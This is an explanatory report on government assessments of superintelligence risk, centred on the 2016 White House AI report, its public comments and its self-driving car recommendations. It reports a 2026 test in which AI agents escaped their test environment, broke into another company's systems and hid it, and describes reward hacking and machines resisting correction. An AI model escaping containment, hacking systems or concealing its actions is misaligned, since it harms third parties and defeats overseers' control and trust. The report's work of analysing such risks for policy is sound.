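# Government assessments of superintelligence risk and what they mean for near-term AI policy

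## What kinds of government report assess superintelligence, and what do their terms mean?

Since 2016, governments, parliaments and experts working for them have published reports on whether machines far more capable than people could endanger humanity, and whether that prospect should shape policy now. The best known is the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published on 12 October 2016. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy", and turned to nearer matters such as self-driving cars, drones, jobs and fairness. Officials and legislators in other countries have since taken up the subject, and American officials have returned to it.

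These documents share a few technical terms but do not always use them in the same sense. The documents also differ in whether anyone has to act on them.

### The main terms

Narrow AI is AI built for particular tasks, such as planning routes on a phone or suggesting purchases in an online shop. A narrow system can be far better than any person at its one task. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gives the example of a chess program: "It plays chess; it can do no other."

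General AI, which later documents usually call AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Among other things, it could draft a letter, find the mistake in an invoice, learn an unfamiliar program and calm an angry customer, as a competent office worker can. Some writers use a less demanding definition. The expert surveys that Bostrom collected concerned machines able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", so two forecasts of "human-level" AI may use different definitions.

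Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. It would outperform people in law, engineering, military planning and persuasion by the kind of margin a pocket calculator has in long division. Usage of this term also varies. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), requires only "a greater intellectual capacity than humans".

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI repeatedly designs better AI until machines are far more intelligent than people. Progress could compound like interest, with each improvement helping to produce the next. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the growth rate will keep falling and growth may never become explosive. The National Science and Technology Council thought explosive growth "far from certain" and considered it just as plausible that machine intelligence would keep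 rising gradually even after passing the human level.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that control is hard or impossible to regain. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both people passively giving control away and AI systems actively undermining it. Loss of control could happen suddenly, or gradually as machines gain economic and governmental influence.

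The closest everyday comparison to loss of control is probably the stock market "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, which Bostrom describes. At 2:32 p.m., a large fund started a program that sold futures contracts at a rate tied to how easily they were trading. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and traded them among themselves. The extra volume registered as healthy trading, so the selling program sped up. At the low point, shares had lost a trillion dollars in value, and some had sold for one cent and others for 100,000 dollars. At 2:45, an automatic breaker halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Bostrom warns that these programs were not very intelligent and that the threat from superintelligence is fundamentally different. The crash was also short because the exchange had installed the breaker beforehand and it worked. In the official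 reports, loss of control means that no such breaker exists or that the machine can get round it.

Long-term risk, in these reports, is the risk that General AI or superintelligence escapes human control, with catastrophe or extinction as the worst outcome. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives an example of the kind of error people have in mind. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt, because its designers asked for dirt collected when they wanted a clean floor. This is a nuisance in a vacuum cleaner, but the same mistake in a machine that could outwit its owners might be impossible to correct. The term "long-term" can mislead because it implies that the risk is distant, even if General AI were to arrive in three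 years.

### Where the worry came from

The argument predates governments' interest in it by half a century. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine early.

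Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made Good's proviso his main subject. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book, Brundage (2015) identifies two claims on which the argument mostly rests. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be kind. The second is that some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources, serve nearly every final goal. A very capable machine with a carelessly chosen goal would therefore tend to resist correction and take things that people need. Bostrom concluded that catastrophe was likely unless designers took great care.

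Brundage found this persuasive but did not think the book had settled how quickly machines would pull ahead. The economist Robin Hanson objected that intelligence consists of many separate skills, with no single way to improve them all, so one project could hardly outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI's future, found surprisingly little evidence that more effort on a technology reliably brings faster progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, suggested that growing complexity might stall research. These objections concern how fast or how far machine intelligence would rise. They weaken the claim about badly chosen goals much less, because that claim requires only that a machine be powerful and hard to correct, however slowly it became so.

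The subject reached a wider public in January 2015 with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January; the total later passed 11,000. Signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. The letter called for research so that AI systems "do what we want them to do", but it asked for no regulation and did not mention superintelligence, which appeared only in the attached paper by Russell and colleagues. Bengio signed the letter in the same month that a magazine printed his doubts about superintelligence. Signing showed that a researcher wanted more safety work but was poor evidence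 of what they expected to happen.

### The documents and how far they bind

Governments have addressed superintelligence in several kinds of document, and how much weight a statement carries depends heavily on which kind it appears in.

| Document | Who writes it | Must anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive-branch report | Officials in ministries, agencies or a president's office | No. Leaders may adopt its recommendations or leave them. |
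| Study by outside advisers | Academics and other experts, at a government's request | No. The government need not even agree with it. |
| Parliamentary committee report | Legislators on the committee, with the help of staff | No. In Britain the government should reply, but need not comply. |
| National strategy | The government of the day | Not in law. It guides ministries' plans and spending until a government drops it. |
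| Executive order | The US president | Federal agencies must, within existing law. A later president can revoke it. |
| Law | The legislature | Yes, everyone it covers, and courts can enforce it. |

The 2016 report belongs in the top row. Staff from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, and from other federal bodies contributed to it. Its assessment of superintelligence was therefore an official position but had no legal force.

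A study by outside advisers has a different standing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, and its advisory panel included people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. World leaders asked for the series at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, but the writers had full discretion over the content. They made no specific policy recommendations and did not claim to speak for the governments that supported the work. Such a study is good evidence of what a broad group of specialists could agree to publish, but little evidence of what any government intends to do.

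British select committees, which investigate a subject and recommend action, are independent of the government and often criticise it. By convention, ministers answer a committee's report within two months, but this can be hard to enforce. When an MP complained in June 2026 that the health department had ignored people who gave evidence to one such inquiry, the chair of the debate replied, in Hansard's *Point of Order*, "I have no power to compel the Department to produce a response". Ministers can also reject what a committee recommends. Civil Service World's *Ministers reject MPs’ proposals on cross-department data sharing* reports that they turned down some of a committee's proposals on official statistics and agreed to look into another, after a delay that disappointed the committee.

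Even a promise to legislate may not soon produce an enforceable law. Rough describes one British example. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. By October 2026, the Labour government had introduced no bill to do that. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers power to make regulations on AI safety, mainly against illegal AI-generated content, but they had not yet used it.

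### Likelihood, timing and policy

Official reports often fail to separate how likely the danger is, how soon it could come, and whether it should change policy now. The National Science and Technology Council's 2016 report covers all three in less than two pages. The Council judged General AI to be decades away, doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely or even possible, and advised that the matter should have little effect on current policy. That advice does not follow from the forecast alone, because it also requires a judgement about the drawbacks and benefits of acting early.

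An estimate of likelihood combines several separate uncertainties. According to Rough, experts dispute whether superintelligence is possible and, if it is, whether it would be impossible to control. Someone who gave each of these a 50% chance, and disaster a 50% chance if both were true, would put the overall risk at one in eight. Someone else might reach the same figure by thinking superintelligence nearly certain but loss of control unlikely. The two would want quite different policies, so a single figure leaves out information that matters for policy.

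For policy, the arrival date of superintelligence matters mainly in relation to how long preparation takes. In the surveys Bostrom reported, the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040, though Bostrom cautioned that the samples were small and that researchers had a poor record of predicting their own field. Given a date like that, governments could delay safety work if it can be done in the last few years, but would need to start at once if learning to control such machines takes decades. Brundage complained on these grounds about newspaper articles that treated the failings of AI in 2015 as a reason to dismiss the worry.

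Policymakers can justify some spending on a danger even if it is improbable. Russell and colleagues compare research on AI safety to home insurance, which people buy although they do not expect a fire. If a house worth 300,000 dollars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being lost each year, the expected loss alone justifies an annual premium of 300 dollars. A 2009 panel of AI researchers reasoned similarly. Its members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion but still thought more research on keeping complex systems predictable would be worthwhile.

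The insurance comparison supports a small research budget, and Russell and colleagues speak only of a "modest" investment. Licensing rules or a halt to development would cost far more, and to justify them a government needs some estimate of the danger and some reason to think the measure would reduce it. A government that fears the danger may still hesitate, because nobody yet knows which rules would help. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

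### AI in December 2026

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. As of December 2026, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades. They do not always stay within their instructions. Rough describes an internal test in the summer of 2026 in which agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and tried to conceal what they had done. Such incidents are evidence that AI systems have some of the abilities a loss of control would require. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* did not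 take the evidence to show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

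## What did the 2016 White House report conclude about superintelligence, and why?

The National Science and Technology Council advised that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, for two main reasons. It judged that General AI was at least decades away, and that the government should adopt nearly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It did recommend some precautions, mainly watching for signs of General AI and funding long-term research.

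### Who wrote it and whom they consulted

The Council coordinates science and technology policy across the federal government. In May 2016 the Obama administration chartered a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence within it to advise on AI and track progress. Ed Felten, a computer scientist and then deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, from the Central Intelligence Agency to the Social Security Administration. The subcommittee finished the report in about five months. The Council's more senior Committee on Technology then reviewed the report and agreed with its contents, and the judgement on superintelligence is formally that committee's.

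Between 24 May and 7 July, the White House held five public workshops with universities and other partners. They covered law and governance in Seattle, social good in Washington, the future of AI in Palo Alto, safety and control in Pittsburgh, and finally social and economic effects in New York. More than 2,000 people attended in person.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2016) also asked the public for written comments on a list of topics, including safety and control, with a deadline of 22 July and a limit of 2,000 words. When Felten and Lyons (2016) released the comments on 6 September, they counted 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. A few respondents appear more than once, so slightly fewer than 161 took part.

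### The public responses

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contains responses that vary widely in length and care. One person wrote only "Use Clarke's three laws!", apparently meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A truck driver feared losing a job to automation. Research institutes, companies and lobby groups sent short essays, several of which discussed superintelligence directly.

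| Respondent | View of superintelligence | What it wanted from the government |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom's group at Oxford) | Possible in the coming decades, and perhaps hard to control without more research | Money for safety research, and no regulation yet |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the control of advanced AI | Likely to come eventually, at an unknown date, with foreseeable control problems | Safety research and cooperation among developers, without broad regulation |
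| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of over 3,000 members | Most AI researchers are sceptical | Money for AI safety engineering, and laws suited to each field of use |
| AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computing society | Decades away, and may never happen | Research on reliable AI, and better public information |
| Niskanen Center, a think tank | Entirely speculative | Calm language, and no intervention until harm becomes realistic |
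| US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby | A fear that rests on a misunderstanding of AI | Reliance on existing laws and expert agencies |

None of these six organisations asked for broad regulation of AI, including the two that were most worried. Bostrom's institute called regulation over superintelligence "extremely premature and undesirable" because the AI systems of 2016 were far too weak to threaten society on that scale. It instead proposed research on how to make a system behave as intended when people can rarely check its work, how to stop it from resisting when people interrupt it, how to prevent it from following its objective so literally that it does harm, and how to infer what people want when they do not always act rationally.

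Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, compared writing an AI system's objective to writing a tax code. Lawmakers struggle to design incentives that have only good effects, even though taxpayers have some goodwill and common sense. An advanced AI system could exploit a badly written objective much faster and without goodwill or common sense. Soares also warned that developers who feared losing a race would cut corners on safety.

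The Chamber of Commerce objected that fears of "rogue AI" depend on machines acquiring a will and consciousness. This is a poor reply to Soares, who had expressly set aside machines that wake up and rebel. He was concerned that a machine might be too effective at pursuing the wrong programmed goal. The Niskanen Center argued more carefully that nobody could quantify the risk, so officials should not speak as though it were known. It thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". In *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Castro and New (2016) likewise urged policymakers not to give in to "unfounded alarmist narratives" about a threat to humanity.

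The two professional societies complained that the public overestimated what AI could do. AAAI said that successes at narrow tasks, such as AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go, had created a false impression of general intelligence. But it also considered AI safety research urgent. It was more willing than Bostrom's institute to contemplate restrictions, and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them.

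Some individuals went further. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin-Madison wanted the government to require transparency about the purpose and methods of all advanced AI systems. He proposed research on detecting hidden systems by their use of energy, computer chips and network capacity. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that General AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

The Council reported a "general consensus" among the commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice was inadvisable at the time. This is a reasonable summary of what the organisations wrote. But the commenters had chosen to take part, and many had a professional or commercial interest in AI, so their agreement does not show what the wider public thought.

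### The reasoning on General AI

The Council's assessment of superintelligence is on pages 7 and 8 of the printed report. Its reasoning has five steps:

1. Narrow AI has made remarkable progress, but a "broad chasm" seems to separate it from General AI. Decades of attempts to reach General AI by extending narrow systems have made little headway, and each application seems to need methods of its own.
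2. General AI is at least decades away. The Council described this as the consensus of private-sector experts and agreed with it.
3. Long-term concerns about superintelligence should therefore have little effect on current policy. Prudence calls for some attention to them, but they "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI".
4. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears are justified. This is the same-policy claim.
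5. The best preparation for the longer-term risks is to tackle the security, privacy and safety risks that AI already poses, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

The Council briefly described the fear that an intelligence explosion could end in human extinction. It called this a "dystopian vision" and noted its long history in science fiction. It contrasted this fear with many researchers' hope that intelligent systems would serve as helpers and teammates. The Council questioned whether and when a highly capable machine would exist, but the passage does not address Bostrom's argument that such a machine, if given a badly chosen goal, would tend to resist correction.

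In footnote 14, the Council reported that expert forecasts of General AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away. It gave reasons to distrust the early dates, noting that AI researchers had a long history of optimism. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Early hopes for machine translation had also proved far too high. The Council added that it was "tempting but incorrect" to infer broad ability from success at one task.

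Simon's mistake is good evidence that experts can badly misjudge a date. But he was right that computers would win, and his error mainly justifies wide uncertainty about when General AI might come. Confidence that it is far off requires another reason, such as the lack of progress from narrow to general systems that the Council described in the first step of its argument.

The Council expresses doubts about an intelligence explosion in footnote 15. These doubts offer little reassurance to people who worry about control rather than speed, because a gradual rise would give people more time to respond but would still end with machines more capable than people.

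The most exact forecast is in the cover letter, which John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed on 12 October 2016. They thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed humans in broadly applicable intelligence in the next 20 years. The phrase in the main text, "at least decades", could mean 20 years or 80.

The forecast and the same-policy claim each support the Council's conclusion independently. If General AI is 50 years off and preparing for it takes 20, a government can wait, even if it will eventually need very different policies. If General AI is only ten years off but the right policies are the same in either case, the government still has no reason to change course. A critic who shows that the forecast was too late has therefore not answered the same-policy claim.

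The Council supported its forecast much better than its claim that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not fears about superintelligence are justified. It did not list the policies it had compared or explain which differences it meant by "almost". Research on controlling superintelligence is one likely difference, since a government sure that the fears were groundless would have little reason to fund it.

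The claim nevertheless fit the advice the White House had just received, in which people who disagreed sharply about the distant future asked for similar things. Bostrom's institute and MIRI, which took superintelligence seriously, wanted safety research and no broad regulation. AAAI, which doubted that superintelligence was realistic, also wanted safety research. Ian Goodfellow, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, asked for early public funding for research on how AI systems could learn what their users want.

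### The forecast and the 2040 survey

On page 23, the Council cited a survey that is hard to reconcile with the cover letter. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked AI researchers when they expected human-level General AI. Eighty percent of respondents believed it would come eventually, and half thought it was at least 50% likely by 2040. Most also expected it to surpass human intelligence at some point.

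It would be odd to hold both forecasts, although they do not strictly contradict each other. The 20 years in the cover letter end in 2036, four years before 2040. If "very unlikely" means a chance of 10% or less, the cumulative chance of General AI would have to rise from at most 10% in 2036 to 50% in 2040. The Council gave no reason to expect such a sudden change.

Part of the gap may come from different definitions. The survey's standard was doing most human professions, which is easier than matching people across all cognitive tasks. Someone could reasonably expect the first by 2040 and the second much later.

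The Council may also have given more weight to what it heard directly. Leading researchers told officials that they saw "no clear path toward General AI". DeepMind, Google's AI company, told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in a written response that AI would need several decades to begin taking account of social and cultural context as people do. Two of DeepMind's founders nevertheless shared the long-term concerns, according to Bostrom's institute. Still, the Council named no survey or other source that established the private-sector consensus it relied on, though it did name one that pointed to an earlier date.

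The report also presented evidence that such forecasts are unreliable. In a footnote on the same page, the Council described a review of 50 years of technology forecasts, which found that predictions more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Another review covered 95 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, most of which had placed General AI within the following 20 years. For such reasons the Council treated the dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey as highly uncertain. The report's cover letter also contained a 20-year forecast, which should have been stated less confidently given the same poor record.

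### What the Council recommended for the long term

The Council made 23 recommendations, none of which contains the term "General AI" or "superintelligence". Many concern near-term issues such as automated vehicles, drones and fairness, but five are relevant to the long term.

Recommendations 10 to 12 concern early warning. At the workshops and related meetings, officials had asked researchers how the government could tell that General AI was approaching, and the Council sorted the answers into three types. Some researchers would look for a single system that could handle broad and loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others would look for one method that replaced several separate ones. A third group would look for solutions to specific technical problems, especially transfer learning, which means applying what a system has learned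 in one task to another. For example, a program trained to translate English into Spanish might learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or to write Russian poetry.

The Council recommended that its subcommittee monitor AI milestones and report regularly to senior officials (Recommendation 10). It also recommended that the government follow progress in other countries (11) and that industry keep the government informed, including about milestones that companies expected to reach soon (12). These measures are sensible and cheap, but the last depends on companies volunteering information. The Council observed that commercial laboratories might become more secretive as they competed, which would make monitoring harder. It proposed no duty to disclose, and it did not say what the government should do when a milestone was close.

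In Recommendation 13, the Council called for prioritizing "basic and long-term AI research". The federal government had spent about 1.1 billion dollars on unclassified research in AI-related technologies in 2015. The Council's main argument for spending more was economic, that companies do too little basic research because they bear its full cost while everyone shares the benefits. "Long-term" here describes research that takes many years to produce benefits. This could include work on controlling General AI, but it could also consist entirely of work on making AI more capable. The Council left detailed research priorities to a companion plan, and none of the 23 recommendations reserves money for studying long-term risk.

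In Recommendation 19, the Council asked AI and safety professionals to work together towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". The Council thought that AI developers still relied partly on intuition and experiment, whereas builders of aircraft, bridges and power plants could use tested theories and established ways of showing that a design was safe. AAAI had asked for the same discipline and for money to create it, but the Council's recommendation included no funding.

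To show what safety engineers would work on, the Council quoted at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers had published that summer. Amodei had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop. The paper illustrates five problems with a cleaning robot:

- The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (negative side effects).
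- If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It should discard sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, though it cannot ask the owner about every object (scalable oversight).
- It should try out ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- Habits that it learned on a factory floor might be dangerous in an office (a change from the training environment).

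These examples are the report's best support for the idea that work on present risks also prepares for later ones. A cleaning robot that blinds itself and a superintelligent machine that deceives its owners could have the same underlying fault. But methods that depend on an engineer noticing the fault and unplugging the robot might not work on a machine that can outwit its supervisors.

In its discussion of safety, the Council also said that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" unless practitioners can be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. Applied to superintelligence, this principle would rule out releasing any machine whose makers did not know how to control it. The Council did not turn the principle into a recommendation or say who should judge whether a developer's confidence was justified.

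### First reactions

MIRI welcomed the report despite its advice that concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on policy. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* called the result "very promising" and the policy recommendations on General AI reasonable. It highlighted the proposed investment in research on longer-term capabilities and expressed hope that the report would lead to a deeper discussion among researchers. MIRI's own submission had asked for research and advised against broad regulation, which helps explain the warm response. MIRI's approval shows that at least one group that took the danger seriously found the same-policy claim acceptable in 2016, though this is weak evidence that the claim was correct.

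President Obama discussed the subject at about the same time in a White House interview alongside Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, published as Wired's *Obama and Joi Ito on AI* (2016). According to MIRI, which quoted his answers, Obama thought that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", and he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He mentioned Elon Musk's concern about superintelligent machines and saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. He thought that if it ever arrived, perhaps in three decades or five, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

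Obama's confidence and the recommendations on milestones both depended on the warning coming early enough. That could happen if AI improved in steps that outsiders could observe, with enough time after the last clear step to learn how to control the resulting AI. The warning might come too late if progress came in a sudden jump or laboratories kept their results secret.

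## What did the 2016 report recommend for self-driving cars, and what came of it?

The National Science and Technology Council devoted about five pages of the 2016 report to automated vehicles and drones, more than twice as many as it gave to superintelligence. It used the vehicles and drones as its worked example of how agencies should handle AI in products the government already regulates.

### The general rule for regulated products

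The Council wanted officials to regulate AI under existing law rather than create a separate body of law for it. When a company adds AI to a car or an aircraft, officials should first ask whether existing rules cover the risk, and adapt them if they don't. They should count the risks that AI removes as well as those it adds. If a new rule would raise costs or delay useful products, they should look for a less burdensome version that protects the public equally well. For vehicles, this meant allowing more uses as evidence of safe operation accumulated.

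Suppose automated cars prevented 1,000 deaths a year from drunk driving and caused 200 through software errors that no human driver would make. A regulator who looked only at the 200 would ban the cars, and 800 more people would die each year. The possible gain is large. Kalra and Paddock noted in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. The White House went further in *Encouraging the Safe and Responsible Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, where it hoped to prevent "the vast majority" of crashes that result from human error. The share of crashes that people cause is not enough to justify that hope, because software makes errors of its own.

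The advice to start from existing rules was hard to apply to self-driving cars. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, while the states test and license drivers. Software that drives fits neither category neatly. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that an automated car could meet every federal standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, could recall such a car, but only after finding the defect.

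### The September 2016 policy

The Department of Transportation had already begun to fill this gap. Three weeks before the Council's report came out, it published a Federal Automated Vehicles Policy in four parts:

- A 15-point safety assessment covered matters such as where a car could drive itself, how it detected other road users and what it did when a part failed. The department asked manufacturers to sign and submit the assessment.
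- A model state policy set out which tasks belonged to the federal government and which to the states, and left the states some room to experiment.
- A review of existing powers explained how NHTSA could interpret its rules flexibly, exempt unusual designs and recall unsafe vehicles.
- A list of possible new powers included approving new automated technology before it reached public roads.

The safety assessment was only a request, so a company that ignored it broke no law. In September 2017, the Trump administration replaced the policy with shorter, 12-point guidance that did not require companies to submit anything. Congress never gave NHTSA the power to approve automated cars in advance.

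The first death came six months later, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over, was watching a television programme on a phone.

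The Board put most of the blame on the inattentive employee but also criticised Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight. It recommended that NHTSA make the safety assessment compulsory. The crash counts against the view of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that policy limited self-driving more than technology did.

### Technical experts in the agencies

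In Recommendation 5, the Council asked agencies to include people with technical knowledge of AI in senior discussions about regulation. In Recommendation 6, it asked them to use every available hiring and exchange scheme, including temporary postings from universities, to bring in people with more varied knowledge of current technology. An official who cannot judge a company's test results has to accept the company's word or refuse permission without good reason.

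NHTSA made one such appointment in 2021, hiring Missy Cummings, a Duke University engineering professor and former Navy pilot, as senior safety adviser. She stayed for about a year. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the Trump administration's staff cuts had fallen heavily on the agency's small vehicle automation team. The Council had not specified a number of posts or a budget, so agencies could satisfy both recommendations with a few short appointments and then lose the expertise.

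### How many miles would prove a car safe?

American drivers kill about one person for every 100 million miles they travel. The Council called matching this record with software "a formidable challenge." Driving has no concise description for a programmer to follow, and obeying every traffic law is not enough. A good driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash or to get past a double-parked van. Each case is rare, but together they are common enough that a self-driving car must handle nearly all of them.

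Rarity also makes safety hard to measure. If a fleet of automated cars is exactly as deadly as human drivers, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is exp(−*n* / 100 million). After 100 million miles, this is still 37%, so a clean record over that distance could easily be luck. To say with 95% confidence that the fleet does no worse than people, the chance of such luck must fall to 5%:

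exp(−*n* / 100 million) = 0.05, so *n* = 100 million × ln 20 ≈ 300 million miles

A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock used a slightly higher human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take the same cars about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, because the estimate requires observing about 96 deaths. By 2015, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

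These figures hold only if the cars stay the same throughout the test, but developers change the software constantly. Less severe harm takes much less driving to measure. There are about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles of human driving, so a fleet that injured nobody could show within about four million miles that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

The RAND figures support the Council's view that rules should develop with the evidence, and Kalra and Paddock also called for adaptive regulation. But the figures also show that no company can prove before launch that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from cars on public roads, and other road users bear part of the risk while that evidence accumulates. Adaptive regulation works only if regulators hear about what goes wrong.

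### Sharing crash data

In Recommendation 7, the Council asked the Department of Transportation to work with industry and researchers on sharing more data. Airlines already had ways to pool incident reports, but the Council found nothing comparable for cars. Only fatal accidents were consistently reported, and states and towns collected data on other accidents in different ways, if at all.

Since June 2021, NHTSA has compelled the companies named in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a company must report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash, for example, killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an airbag. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) reports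 that NHTSA has amended the order three times. The agency's chief counsel presented the latest version, in force since June 2025, as a way for manufacturers to spend less time on "unnecessary process", but the duty to report serious crashes has remained under administrations of both parties.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks, in part because it judged that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business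 that December.

NHTSA could not have imposed such a penalty under a voluntary scheme. But California, not NHTSA, took the cars off the road, using a permit system that the federal government does not have.

The order carries out much of Recommendation 7, with two gaps. Companies report crashes but not the miles their whole fleets have driven, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the federal data alone. The order also does not cover near misses, which the Council wanted reported because they are more common than crashes and so reveal problems sooner.

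### What the driverless fleets show

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, publishes its mileage, so its cars can be compared with human drivers. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published such a comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers used police crash records from the same areas and adjusted for crashes that people never report.

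| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Causing a suspected serious injury or death | 85% lower |
| Injuring a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Injuring a cyclist | 82% lower |
| Between vehicles at an intersection, with an injury | 96% lower |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, though the estimate for serious injuries is based on only a handful of crashes and has a margin of error from about 39% to 99%. The researchers worked for the company whose cars they assessed. To adjust for unreported crashes, they had to judge how many there were, and the human drivers included people in old cars without modern safety equipment. All this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 80% or more. But the results cover one company's cars on city streets in mostly good weather, so they are weak evidence about other developers' cars or about driving on motorways or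 in snow.

Waymo's 56.7 million miles are too few to show whether its cars are less deadly than human drivers. At the human rate, that distance would bring about 0.6 deaths, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a better than even chance of having none. By September 2025, Waymo had reached 127 million miles, still less than half of the RAND minimum. It is also unclear how to count some deaths. In January 2025, a speeding human driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo taxi, and a person died. The death belongs in a count of fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, but better driving software could hardly have prevented it.

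The failures of 2026 look much like the rare cases the Council had in mind. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that people in Houston saw one Waymo car trying to enter a carpool lane in the wrong direction in March and another driving into floodwater in April. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

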